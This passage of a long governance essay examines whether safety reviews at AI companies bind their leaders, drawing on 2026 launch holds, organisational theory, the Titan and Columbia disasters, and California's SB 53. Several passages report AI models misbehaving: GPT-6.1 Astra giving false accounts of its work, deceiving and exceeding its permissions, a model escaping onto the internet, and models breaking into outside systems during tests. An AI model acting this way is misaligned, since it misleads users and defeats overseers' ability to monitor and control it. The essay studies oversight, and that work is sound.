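Of all the 2026 decisions, this one looks most like a safety check blocking a release. The company had a launch date, tests found a problem, and the launch did not happen. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail.

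His comparison also shows why the decision is hard to interpret. A carmaker that wants to stay in business will not want to sell that car, even if no inspector forbids it. Customers are likewise unlikely to want an AI agent that gives false reports about the work they pay it to do. Altman may have planned to launch in October, read the results and decided that the model was a bad product. In that case, the tests would have given him useful information, perhaps very useful, but would not have constrained him.

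OpenAI could also wait because it had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relayed a CNBC report. If Heron is a modest improvement on a model that already sells well, shelving it would cost the company much less than shelving its only product, and even a weak safety process might stop the release.

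It is unclear whether any written rule required the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as areas that still needed research. It set no separate threshold for telling users something false about a finished task. The framework might still have mattered indirectly. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as its predecessor, it needed safeguards suitable for a Critical model, and a tendency to exceed its permissions could have made those safeguards inadequate. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the decision in this way, or to have published the bar that the model missed.

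### Who made OpenAI's decisions

No public account appears to show that the SAG or the SSC forced any of OpenAI's four decisions in 2026. The company announced each as its own decision, and safety executives such as Glaese and Jain explained some of them to reporters. When OpenAI later described holding back GPT-6.1, it wrote that it does this "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", without naming a person or committee.

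The SAG may well have recommended some or all of these holds. Under the framework, it should at least have decided whether Astra was Critical. But if leaders accepted its advice because they agreed with it, the advice did not bind them. The SSC could also have influenced the holds privately, since boards often get what they want by raising a concern before they issue a formal order.

OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that leaders made the choices themselves. The company had regulators to reassure, and evidence that a committee could stop a launch would have helped. But a company might prefer not to reveal that a committee had overruled its chief executive, particularly before selling shares to the public, so the silence does not show that the committees did nothing.

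### Holds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during cyber tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so the halt seems to have been voluntary. It shows that a company can stop some of its work without a binding commitment, which counts in favour of Anthropic's leaders but not its rules.

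Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder to assess. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown, and a voluntary delay by Meta supported his case. In his reported remarks, he did not connect the delay with the promise in Meta's framework to stop development at a critical threshold.

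Binding rules matter less if Zuckerberg is right that companies already have enough reason to be careful. But his example comes from a few months when the reasons to be careful were unusually strong, because several developers had just embarrassed themselves in public.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1. The procedure works roughly as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site:

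1. The training team makes a written argument that the run is safe. It covers how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the environment contains the model, and how monitors would catch a problem.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Several senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

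The reviewers include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also describes the reviewers' individual veto, and adds that a run's leaders should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The SSC should have access to the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them. Staff should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if they discover a new problem that could undermine a safety case, such as a hole in the sandbox.

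A veto is a much stronger power than the SAG's power to recommend. If each of three leaders would independently veto a dubious run 30% of the time, the chance that at least one stops it is about 66%. If all three read the same summary and react the same way, the chance is only 30%, the same as with one reviewer. The dissent report could make a real difference because it gives the leaders something to read that the training team did not write.

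All three leaders also work for the chief executive. If Heron's head of safety vetoes a run that the chief executive wants to start, the guidelines, as reported, do not give her the right to overrule him, but they do not clearly deny it. She could also ask him to reconsider, or replace him with someone more likely to approve the run. Replacing him would take longer than rejecting a recommendation, and people would notice.

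OpenAI presented these measures as early guidelines and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Reviewers who objected to a launch could not use them to veto it, and they gave a leader who lost an argument over a training run no way to get permission.

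By November, OpenAI had made part of the plan compulsory. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A system called Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever the job needs more output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks the number with Control Room. If a monitor or a staff member has ended the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job it covers has to wait.

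This comes closer to binding people in advance than anything else in OpenAI's published procedures, because a researcher who ignores an order to stop cannot simply keep the job running. It would also have helped on 20 September, but only by shortening the time between the decision to stop and the end of the model's output. Most of the two and a half hours may have passed before anyone made that decision. Control Room does not restrain the people who approve safety cases or control the software. If the chief executive can order an approval, the software will carry out her decision just as it would a reviewer's.

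### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI announced two safety reviews, one before internal use and one before release. The September guidelines leave out both stages. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the "combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

A flexible test makes sense because a fixed score would suit some stages badly. During research, when staff know little about a model's tendencies, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model with email and company files, the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. But "sufficient" also gives leaders considerable discretion, since nobody outside the company knows what would count as insufficient.

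The overview also does not specify who can refuse, and it does not require anyone to consult the SAG. If Heron passed its first review after a brief meeting between its engineers and their manager, the company could truthfully announce that Heron had passed a safety review. A company whose reviewers spent a month on the evidence and had the power to refuse could make the same announcement.

The two requirements would restrict leaders more if OpenAI published details such as who approves each stage, whether the chief executive can overrule a veto, and which training runs count as "frontier". Most of these details would fit on a page, and none would reveal how its models work.

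### Working gates or public pressure

One explanation of the 2026 holds is that OpenAI's gates worked. Astra reached a threshold that the company had written more than a year earlier, and the company applied it. Tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 before any customer did. A monitor caught the September escape, whereas another company had discovered the attack in July. In a post summarised in the AI-assisted article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models had hurt the company competitively.

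The other explanation is that leaders were responding to public incidents, regulators and an upcoming share sale. All four decisions came within about ten weeks of Hugging Face disclosing the attack. Earlier, executives had put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, Frenkel and colleagues reported. OpenAI acknowledged some later incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 a day before its developer conference and about two weeks after Altman publicly supported a slower pace of development.

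The share sale is the weakest part of this explanation. A company preparing to list its shares has strong reasons both to avoid another disaster and to show investors an impressive new model. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the sale influenced any of the decisions.

Public pressure can also exist alongside working gates. In the Heron example, an early launch was worth 10 to the chief executive and an open override carried a penalty of 15. If a scandal makes employees and directors much less forgiving and raises that penalty to 25, she may still want to launch, but the process binds her more firmly than before. If the scandal instead makes her fear a second one so much that launching is worth −5 to her, she will wait even without reviewers. In both cases, the company announces that Heron has not met its safety standards.

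The difference will be visible once public pressure fades. A chief executive who waited only because she feared a scandal will again want to launch once people have forgotten the last one. If the launch is again worth 10, her reviewers can deter her from openly overriding them if the penalty for doing so is still 15, but not if it fell along with public attention.

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 are a partial test of whether its safety process binds its leaders. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the decline in monitorability, and 25 days later it held back GPT-6.1. The newer model may have been worse, and its higher rate of deception supports this. But the September escape happened between the two decisions, so OpenAI may have tightened its release standard in response. If the company published the standard, the date it was written and both models' results, outsiders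 could check whether GPT-6 would have met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

Internal company records would be even better evidence. For GPT-6.1, the most useful would be the SAG's dated recommendation and anything Altman wrote after he saw the test results but before he knew what the SAG advised. If he argued for an October launch, the SAG recommended against it, and the launch didn't happen, that would be good evidence that the process bound him. If he cancelled the launch before the SAG met, the group made no difference in this case, though it might have in another.

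Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the shelving but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions. He said they should not depend only on a voluntary process. According to the Hindustan Times, even METR could not share everything it found at OpenAI. An assessor who can read the messages but cannot describe them to outsiders would help the board more than the public.

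The rewritten Preparedness Framework could also provide evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI started the rewrite after Astra neared the Critical threshold. If the new text makes deception or poor monitorability a reason to refuse a launch, and specifies who can refuse it, leaders will have given up some of the freedom they used in September. If it leaves both questions to their judgement, the decision in the next case like GPT-6.1 will still depend on what they want.

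### The cases compared

The table rates each decision by whether it shows a process prevailing over leaders who wanted to go ahead. A hold rated "uninformative" may still have prevented serious harm, because the rating describes only the public evidence. The table leaves out who made each decision because no public account establishes this for any of the holds.

| Decision | What prompted concern | What leaders wanted | Known cost | Did a rule require it? | Evidence about binding |
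|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Staff alleged rushed tests | A launch in May | None from waiting, since it launched | No reported finding required a delay | Weak evidence against, if the employees are right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 launches, 2025 | Critics said that safety documents came late | To launch | None known | Unclear | Uninformative |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | General availability | Stalled research and some blocked legitimate use | Yes, it required safeguards | Weak evidence for |
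| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack and early results from Astra | Unknown | Two weeks, longer for the largest run, and 20% more computing for monitored work | Partly | Uninformative |
| OpenAI's September stop | A model's escape onto the internet | Unknown | 11 days | Only for the affected run, if the alert was severe | Uninformative |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding permissions | An October launch, before the test results | A delayed product | No published rule clearly did | Uninformative, though one dated message could change this |
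| Anthropic's halt and pause | Break-ins by its models during tests | Unknown | Several weeks for some training environments | Apparently not | Uninformative |
| Meta's Muse delay | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | A delayed product | Unclear | Uninformative |

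## When leaders are also the main technical authorities

Suppose Heron may launch without extra safeguards only if it solves no more than eight of twenty laboratory-planning tasks, and it solves nine. The reviewers recommend waiting. A chief executive with a background in finance would struggle to dispute the result, because she can't tell a fair test from an unfair one. A chief executive who spent ten years designing such tests may notice that two of the tasks closely resemble Heron's training data, and conclude that its true score is seven. She may well be right, but she also wants to launch on Tuesday, and nobody in the company has more authority than she does on the technical question.

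The expert believes she has corrected a measurement, not overridden anyone, and that the limit no longer applies with the corrected score. An auditor who reads the file later will see what looks like an ordinary scientific disagreement.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate several projects that look alike at first. The boss learns how all the projects would turn out with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e, and in that case proposes a project. If the boss knows how the projects would turn out, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something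 worse by herself. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose Heron's chief executive is the boss, her lead reviewer is the subordinate, and he understands the evidence 80% of the time. His view decides when he understands the evidence and she doesn't. If she understands it 20% of the time, his view decides in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cases. If she understands it 80% of the time, his view decides in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. He is equally good at his job in both scenarios, and she has the same right to overrule him.

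E measures how well the chief executive understands a particular decision, so even one who is a brilliant researcher can have a low E in a week with twelve decisions to make. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, because a boss with no time to investigate has to accept the subordinate's recommendation. An expert in a hurry may need her reviewers almost as much as the chief executive from finance does, though she is less likely to realise it.

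### How reviewers respond to an expert boss

The 16% figure is based on the assumption that the reviewer works equally hard for both bosses, but in the model he works less for the better-informed one. Investigating takes effort, which is wasted whenever the boss turns out to be informed and decides for herself. He therefore works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains from having his preferred choice adopted.

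To see how much this could matter, suppose the reviewer's chance of understanding the evidence, e, falls as his boss's knowledge, E, rises, so that e = 1 − E.

| Leader understands | Reviewer understands | Reviewer's view decides | Neither understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

In this example, the company with the expert leader is no less likely to miss a problem than the company with the ignorant one, because her reviewer puts in less effort, which cancels out what she adds. A company with a half-informed leader is the most likely to miss one, because her knowledge discourages the reviewer but isn't enough to replace his work. Other assumptions about effort would give different percentages, and many reviewers would work hard anyway because they don't want Heron to hurt anybody.

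Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where the boss and the subordinate both know in advance what counts as bad work, and closer attention from the boss makes the subordinate behave better. An expert chief executive who checks whether a reviewer ran the agreed tests properly gives him a reason to do so. If she instead reads the results herself and announces her own verdict, he may put less effort into the review.

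The boss may also learn less from her reviewer. Suppose he knows which of Heron's thousands of logs are worth reading. If he tells her, she is more likely to understand the evidence and decide for herself, which suits him only if they usually want the same thing. In the model, he tells her only if β, the share of his benefit that he can expect from her informed choice, is greater than e. If e is 0.8, he withholds the list of logs when β is 0.3 and shares it when β is 0.9. A reviewer with the formal right to decide gains from informing her, since she can't use the information to overrule him. Giving him a veto might therefore lead him to share more evidence, even if he never uses the veto.

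### Where the model fits badly

In the model, a boss who knows nothing would never start a project alone, because some projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The head of an AI company, however, may already have a project and a launch date. If her reviewers can't make sense of the evidence either, she may well take their lack of objection as permission to go ahead.

The model also assumes that anyone who investigates either learns the truth or knows that he has failed to. Real experts can be confident and wrong, and a leader who wants to launch is more likely to be wrong in the direction she prefers. Optimism had a similar effect on the managers who kept selling a failing valve. The model also counts only benefits to the boss and the subordinate, so it leaves out the harm an unsafe AI model could do to everyone else.

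Real authority is also weaker than the power to bind. In the 64% of cases where the uninformed chief executive accepts her reviewer's advice, she has no settled view for him to overrule. He has a lot of influence over her, but he may lose it the first time she reads the evidence and disagrees. To bind her when she is informed, he needs some of the formal authority.

### Who judges the evidence at AI companies

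Anthropic combines technical judgement with leadership more than most of its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the company's plans for training and release. The approvals clause does not settle what happens if the two disagree.

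The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, oversees its resources and receives reports of possible breaches. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to create the post, according to GovAI. Two co-founders have held it. The website AI Productivity reported that when Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, was taking over from Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer.

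Whether Kaplan still has the job is less certain. Expansión's profile of the founders, *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (November 2026), lists model evaluation and risk reduction among his responsibilities, which is consistent with his holding the post but doesn't confirm it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the "CSO", or chief science officer, as one of the people who could veto major advances. Mowshowitz apparently took Kaplan to be the scaling officer when version 3.0 came out.

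Kaplan is well qualified to understand a warning. According to Expansión, he worked with Amodei on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, and developed Constitutional AI, a way of training models to follow written principles. If he is still the officer, he may have to judge whether a method he developed has made a model safe. He may know the method's faults better than anyone, or he may find them harder to see because the work is his own.

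Some of Anthropic's rules reduce this problem. At least one executive who does not report to the officer can receive reports of breaches, and a board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer's own conduct. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, so others who know enough to dispute his reading can see the evidence. They can object, but he and Amodei still make the decision.

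OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came from start-ups and investing and is not the company's leading researcher. He therefore has to rely more on other people's reading of the evidence, including that of the senior leaders who review safety cases for training. Whoever he trusts to explain a safety case has much of the real authority over it. If that person is the head of research, they may want the training run to go ahead as much as Altman does. Having a leader without technical knowledge can thus move the conflict of interest to a lower level without removing it.

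Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, combines the roles less formally. He is a co-founder and engineer with a stake worth about $30 billion, and employees say he helped make many of the daily security decisions. Their account does not show that he runs a release gate or that he was among the executives who rejected the warning about monitoring. But if it is accurate, someone with a large financial interest in fast launches helped decide technical questions on which safe testing depended.

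Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, is led by an AI researcher. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. In April 2025, the company wrote that Shane Legg, another founder and its chief AGI scientist, led its council on the safety of very advanced AI. Hassabis reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is not an AI researcher. Pichai could overrule Hassabis but would probably depend on him to explain what was at stake.

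Elon Musk, xAI's founder and chief executive, has run rocket and car companies but is not an AI researcher. xAI's 2025 framework planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Musk's engineering background could help him ask them good questions, but it could also give him more confidence than his knowledge of AI justifies. There appears to be no public evidence of him rejecting a risk owner's technical findings, so both effects are only possibilities.

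### Boards that depend on the experts they oversee

Aghion and Tirole's model also applies one level up, with the board as the boss and the chief executive as the subordinate. Suppose Heron's directors understand a launch decision 10% of the time and the chief executive understands it 90% of the time. Even though the directors can dismiss her, her view decides whenever she understands the decision and they don't. That happens in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. OpenAI's former directors had much the same difficulty when they depended on Altman for information they could not check.

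Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan should know a lot about weighing evidence on products that can kill people. But neither man is an AI researcher, so both would have to question Amodei and Kaplan about a field in which Amodei and Kaplan are the experts.

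Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and claims that the founders and employees can together overrule it. If he is right, the founders have most of the technical knowledge and, with enough support from employees, the votes to overrule the trust.

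Zico Kolter, who became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. His expertise gave the committee an advantage from the start of his term because he can understand what a test measures without an explanation from OpenAI's managers, though he still depends on them for the results.

A board can also lose real authority by getting involved too late. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer approve a Risk Report before sharing it with the board and the trust, except in the marginal-risk cases that need the consent of both bodies. If the company had already released the model by then, directors who objected would have to withdraw a model that customers were using.

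Withdrawing a product after launch does more damage than refusing permission to launch it. Suppose that withdrawing Heron would do 6 units of damage to the company, and the directors think the launch was a mistake that does 4 units of damage. They would let it stand, although they would have refused permission if anyone had asked them a week earlier. They would withdraw Heron only if they thought the mistake did more than 6 units of damage. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. It suits decisions where small mistakes are tolerable, but it suits a release less well if the harm can happen in the first week.

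Anthropic sends its directors each report along with the internal criticism of it. This takes little effort and helps directors who aren't experts, because they may be able to tell whether anyone has answered an internal objection to an argument even if they can't find the flaw themselves.

### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush had a degree in aerospace engineering, ran the company OceanGate and led the design of its carbon-fibre submersible, the Titan. He was piloting it towards the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023 when it imploded, killing all five people on board.

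In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that raised concerns about the hull and other parts of the Titan submersible. OceanGate fired him within days. In the lawsuit that followed, the company argued that he was not an engineer and that it had not hired him to do engineering work on the vessel. This argument challenged his standing to judge the hull but did not address whether the hull was sound.

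An engineering qualification might not have protected him either. Tony Nissen, then OceanGate's engineering director, testified to the US Coast Guard's inquiry that he refused to approve a trip to the Titanic in 2019 because the hull was not behaving as expected, and that Rush fired him. The Titan didn't go to the wreck that year, and the company later replaced the hull. On Nissen's account, his technical objection prevailed that time but he lost his job over it, and his successors presumably knew that.

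After a dive in July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang and sensors on the new hull recorded a change in its behaviour, but OceanGate kept using the hull.

In its 2025 report on the disaster, the US Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. It also blamed a workplace where the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, discouraged people from raising concerns. These findings come from an official inquiry that heard sworn evidence, not from a court.

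Rush travelled in the hull himself, so he had a strong personal reason to want it to be safe. Greed or indifference to passengers therefore can't fully explain what he did. He seems to have trusted his own judgement over his critics', and he had the power to remove them. An AI company's leader who sincerely believes in her model could make the same mistake, even if it would harm her too.

OceanGate is an extreme case, though, and people study it because it ended in disaster. It shows how an expert leader can defeat a technical review, but not how often this happens. Some engineers who ignored their critics built aircraft and rockets that worked. OceanGate was also a small company whose founder could dominate every technical discussion, while a large AI developer has hundreds of researchers who can follow the argument.

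### Columbia and the separation of roles

Managers can miss a warning without firing anyone, as happened at NASA in 2003. Foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch that January. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but the managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its way home sixteen days after launch, killing seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had been required to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they would normally expect managers to require proof that it was safe. The board also objected that the programme controlled its own technical requirements. Managers who had to keep to a schedule could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

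The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements, approve every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Heron's expert chief executive could still point out the two doubtful tasks, but someone with no stake in the Tuesday deadline would decide whether to remove them from the score.

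NASA later set up separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. This obliges a programme manager to take a serious disagreement to someone more senior, and leaves a record of it. The disagreement can still reach the agency's administrator, who makes the final decision and also has to consider schedules.

The investigators took the US Navy as one of their models. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that its crew can recover from flooding. It divides the work among three groups:

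- Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and may choose only among options that are technically acceptable.
- A technical authority sets the standards and decides which options are acceptable.
- A separate safety and quality organisation checks that the work meets the standards, using measurements and test records that others can verify.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since SUBSAFE began, it had lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs and training must explain part of the improvement, but a record this good over four decades is still evidence that SUBSAFE helped, and no AI company has a comparable record yet.

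All three groups belong to the Navy, so a company might be able to separate the roles without bringing in outsiders. But the Navy doesn't lose customers to a rival if a submarine is late, and its engineers know what pressure a hull must withstand. Reviewers of a new AI model may disagree about what would make it safe, so a technical authority would have to make judgements that are far easier to dispute than whether a weld is sound.

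### The case for expert leaders

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has long argued that organisations do better when led by experts in their core business. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), she looked at the highest-ranked American hospitals for cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Quality scores were about 25% higher at hospitals run by doctors than at those run by professional managers.

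The study compared hospitals at one point in time, so it can't show that the doctors caused the difference. Excellent hospitals may attract eminent doctors as leaders more easily. The study also measured the quality of care, not whether leaders accepted limits on their own decisions. Still, a leader who has treated patients probably understands more quickly why a nurse is alarmed, and a leader who has trained models could have a similar advantage.

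Amodei's decision to delay training by six weeks may be an example. He described the delay as proactive and not prompted by any particular safety problem, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety and security work. It announced these measures eleven days after its shares began trading. A chief executive who had to wait for a reviewer to raise a serious concern might have started the next training run in November as planned.

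In his essay, Amodei writes that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His November decision shows that he was willing then, but being an expert doesn't oblige him to hold back again. If he later decides that nothing looks wrong, his scientific reputation will make it harder for a colleague to argue that something does.

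Independent reviewers may know too little. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and to understand how such tests can mislead. They must also have no financial interests in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. Few people meet all these conditions, because the best way to learn how the newest models behave is to work for a company that builds them. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this kind of review, and treats it as an experiment.

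An independent reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise may approve everything because he can't find a fault, or refuse everything because he is afraid of missing one. If he has a veto, his refusals will bind the chief executive, but she won't learn much about Heron from them. Her complaint that he doesn't understand the model would then be fair.

### When expertise helps a gate

A leader's knowledge does the most good when the leader can use it to raise objections but not to overrule the reviewers' objections. Suppose Heron's reviewers spot 80% of dangerous models and its chief executive, reading the evidence herself, spots 50%. The reviewers and the chief executive each wrongly object to 10% of safe models, and their mistakes are unrelated.

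| Who can make Heron wait | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers alone | 80% | 10% |
| The chief executive alone | 50% | 10% |
| Either of them | 90% | 19% |
| Only both together | 40% | 1% |

If either the leader or the reviewers can stop a model, her expertise raises the share of dangerous models they catch from 80% to 90%. If she holds a model back only when the reviewers object and she agrees with them, the share falls to 40%, even though she knows just as much. But letting either side stop a model nearly doubles the number of safe models the company holds back by mistake, and a leader could reasonably decide that minor risks don't justify this. The gain also shrinks if she and the reviewers learned from the same people and overlook the same things.

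A leader's expertise is more dangerous if she built the system she is judging, chose the test, and can dismiss the person who disagrees with her. Rush had at least two of these advantages over his critics. A company can remove each of them separately, by committing to the test before the results arrive, having someone else certify work the leader designed, and letting only the board dismiss the head reviewer.

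An expert may also know how to get around a technical barrier. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of whole research teams, developers show that even insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations in every case. But if it builds such a model while clearly ahead of its competitors, it has committed to require a strong safety argument of this kind, and to delay development and release as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The recommendation on insiders covers misuse of a model, not the decision to release one, but the same principle applies to an automatic stop on training, which won't restrain a chief executive who has the password and knows how to override it.

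In the dispute over Heron's score, the chief executive could send her objection in writing to a technical authority with no stake in the launch date. That person might agree that the two tasks were unfair and have the evaluators replace them. If Heron then solved eight or fewer, it could launch a week late, and her expertise would have kept a flawed test from blocking a good model. If it still solved nine and she still wanted to launch, she could no longer claim that she was correcting a flawed test.

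## Laws, agreements and outside assessors

Heron's chief executive can replace her reviewers and rewrite her framework, but she cannot change California law. People outside her company can affect the launch in three ways. A judge could order her to stop. A regulator could fine the company afterwards, which would make the launch more expensive but not prevent it. A law could also make her publish the reviewers' advice, so that everyone could see if she had ignored it.

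Making a breach public can lead to fines and court orders, because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about. But these penalties take months, so if Heron launches on Tuesday, as it may, they would come after the launch.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and makes sure that staff follow the framework.

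The company chooses what its framework says. If Heron's framework says that the chief executive decides after hearing from her reviewers, she obeys the law when she overrules them. But the company breaks the law if its framework rules out releasing a Tier 2 model without strong safeguards and she releases one anyway. This partly answers Hobbes, because the company cannot undo a breach by editing the framework afterwards.

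It can edit the text beforehand, though, and the law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so Heron's upload of company files would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face met either description.

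SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It protects them when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. The engineer who noticed Heron's upload might not be one of these employees, and the law does not list a conversation with an assessor such as METR as a protected report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The briefings could help with the problem that OpenAI had in July, when signs of trouble did not reach the people in charge, although up to three months could pass before the next briefing.

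Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. If launching Heron early would bring in $50 million, a leader who cared only about money would launch and pay the fine, though the bad publicity might worry her more than the fine.

### When a company writes the rule it must follow

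In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Midas said that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards in case such a model worked against its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

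OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. The company said its indirect tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it also wrote the sentence, chose the indirect tests and judged the results. Its framework listed long-range autonomy as an area that still needed research, so OpenAI's defence depended on the absence of an ability for which it had set no threshold. If Heron's chief executive wanted to reinterpret a rule, she would look for one like this.

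Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to decide what a company's safety framework means, and the court can reject the company's reinterpretation. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it. A court might treat a safety framework the same way, which would give companies a reason to write clearly. California does not appear to have announced a finding on the Midas complaint, so nobody knows whether a court would do this.

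SB 53 could also weaken companies' promises. A developer that writes "we will pause" and then doesn't can end up in court, so companies have a reason to write something harder to violate, such as "we may consider pausing". The law lists the subjects companies must address but sets no minimum for what they promise on each.

### The committee that can halt a release

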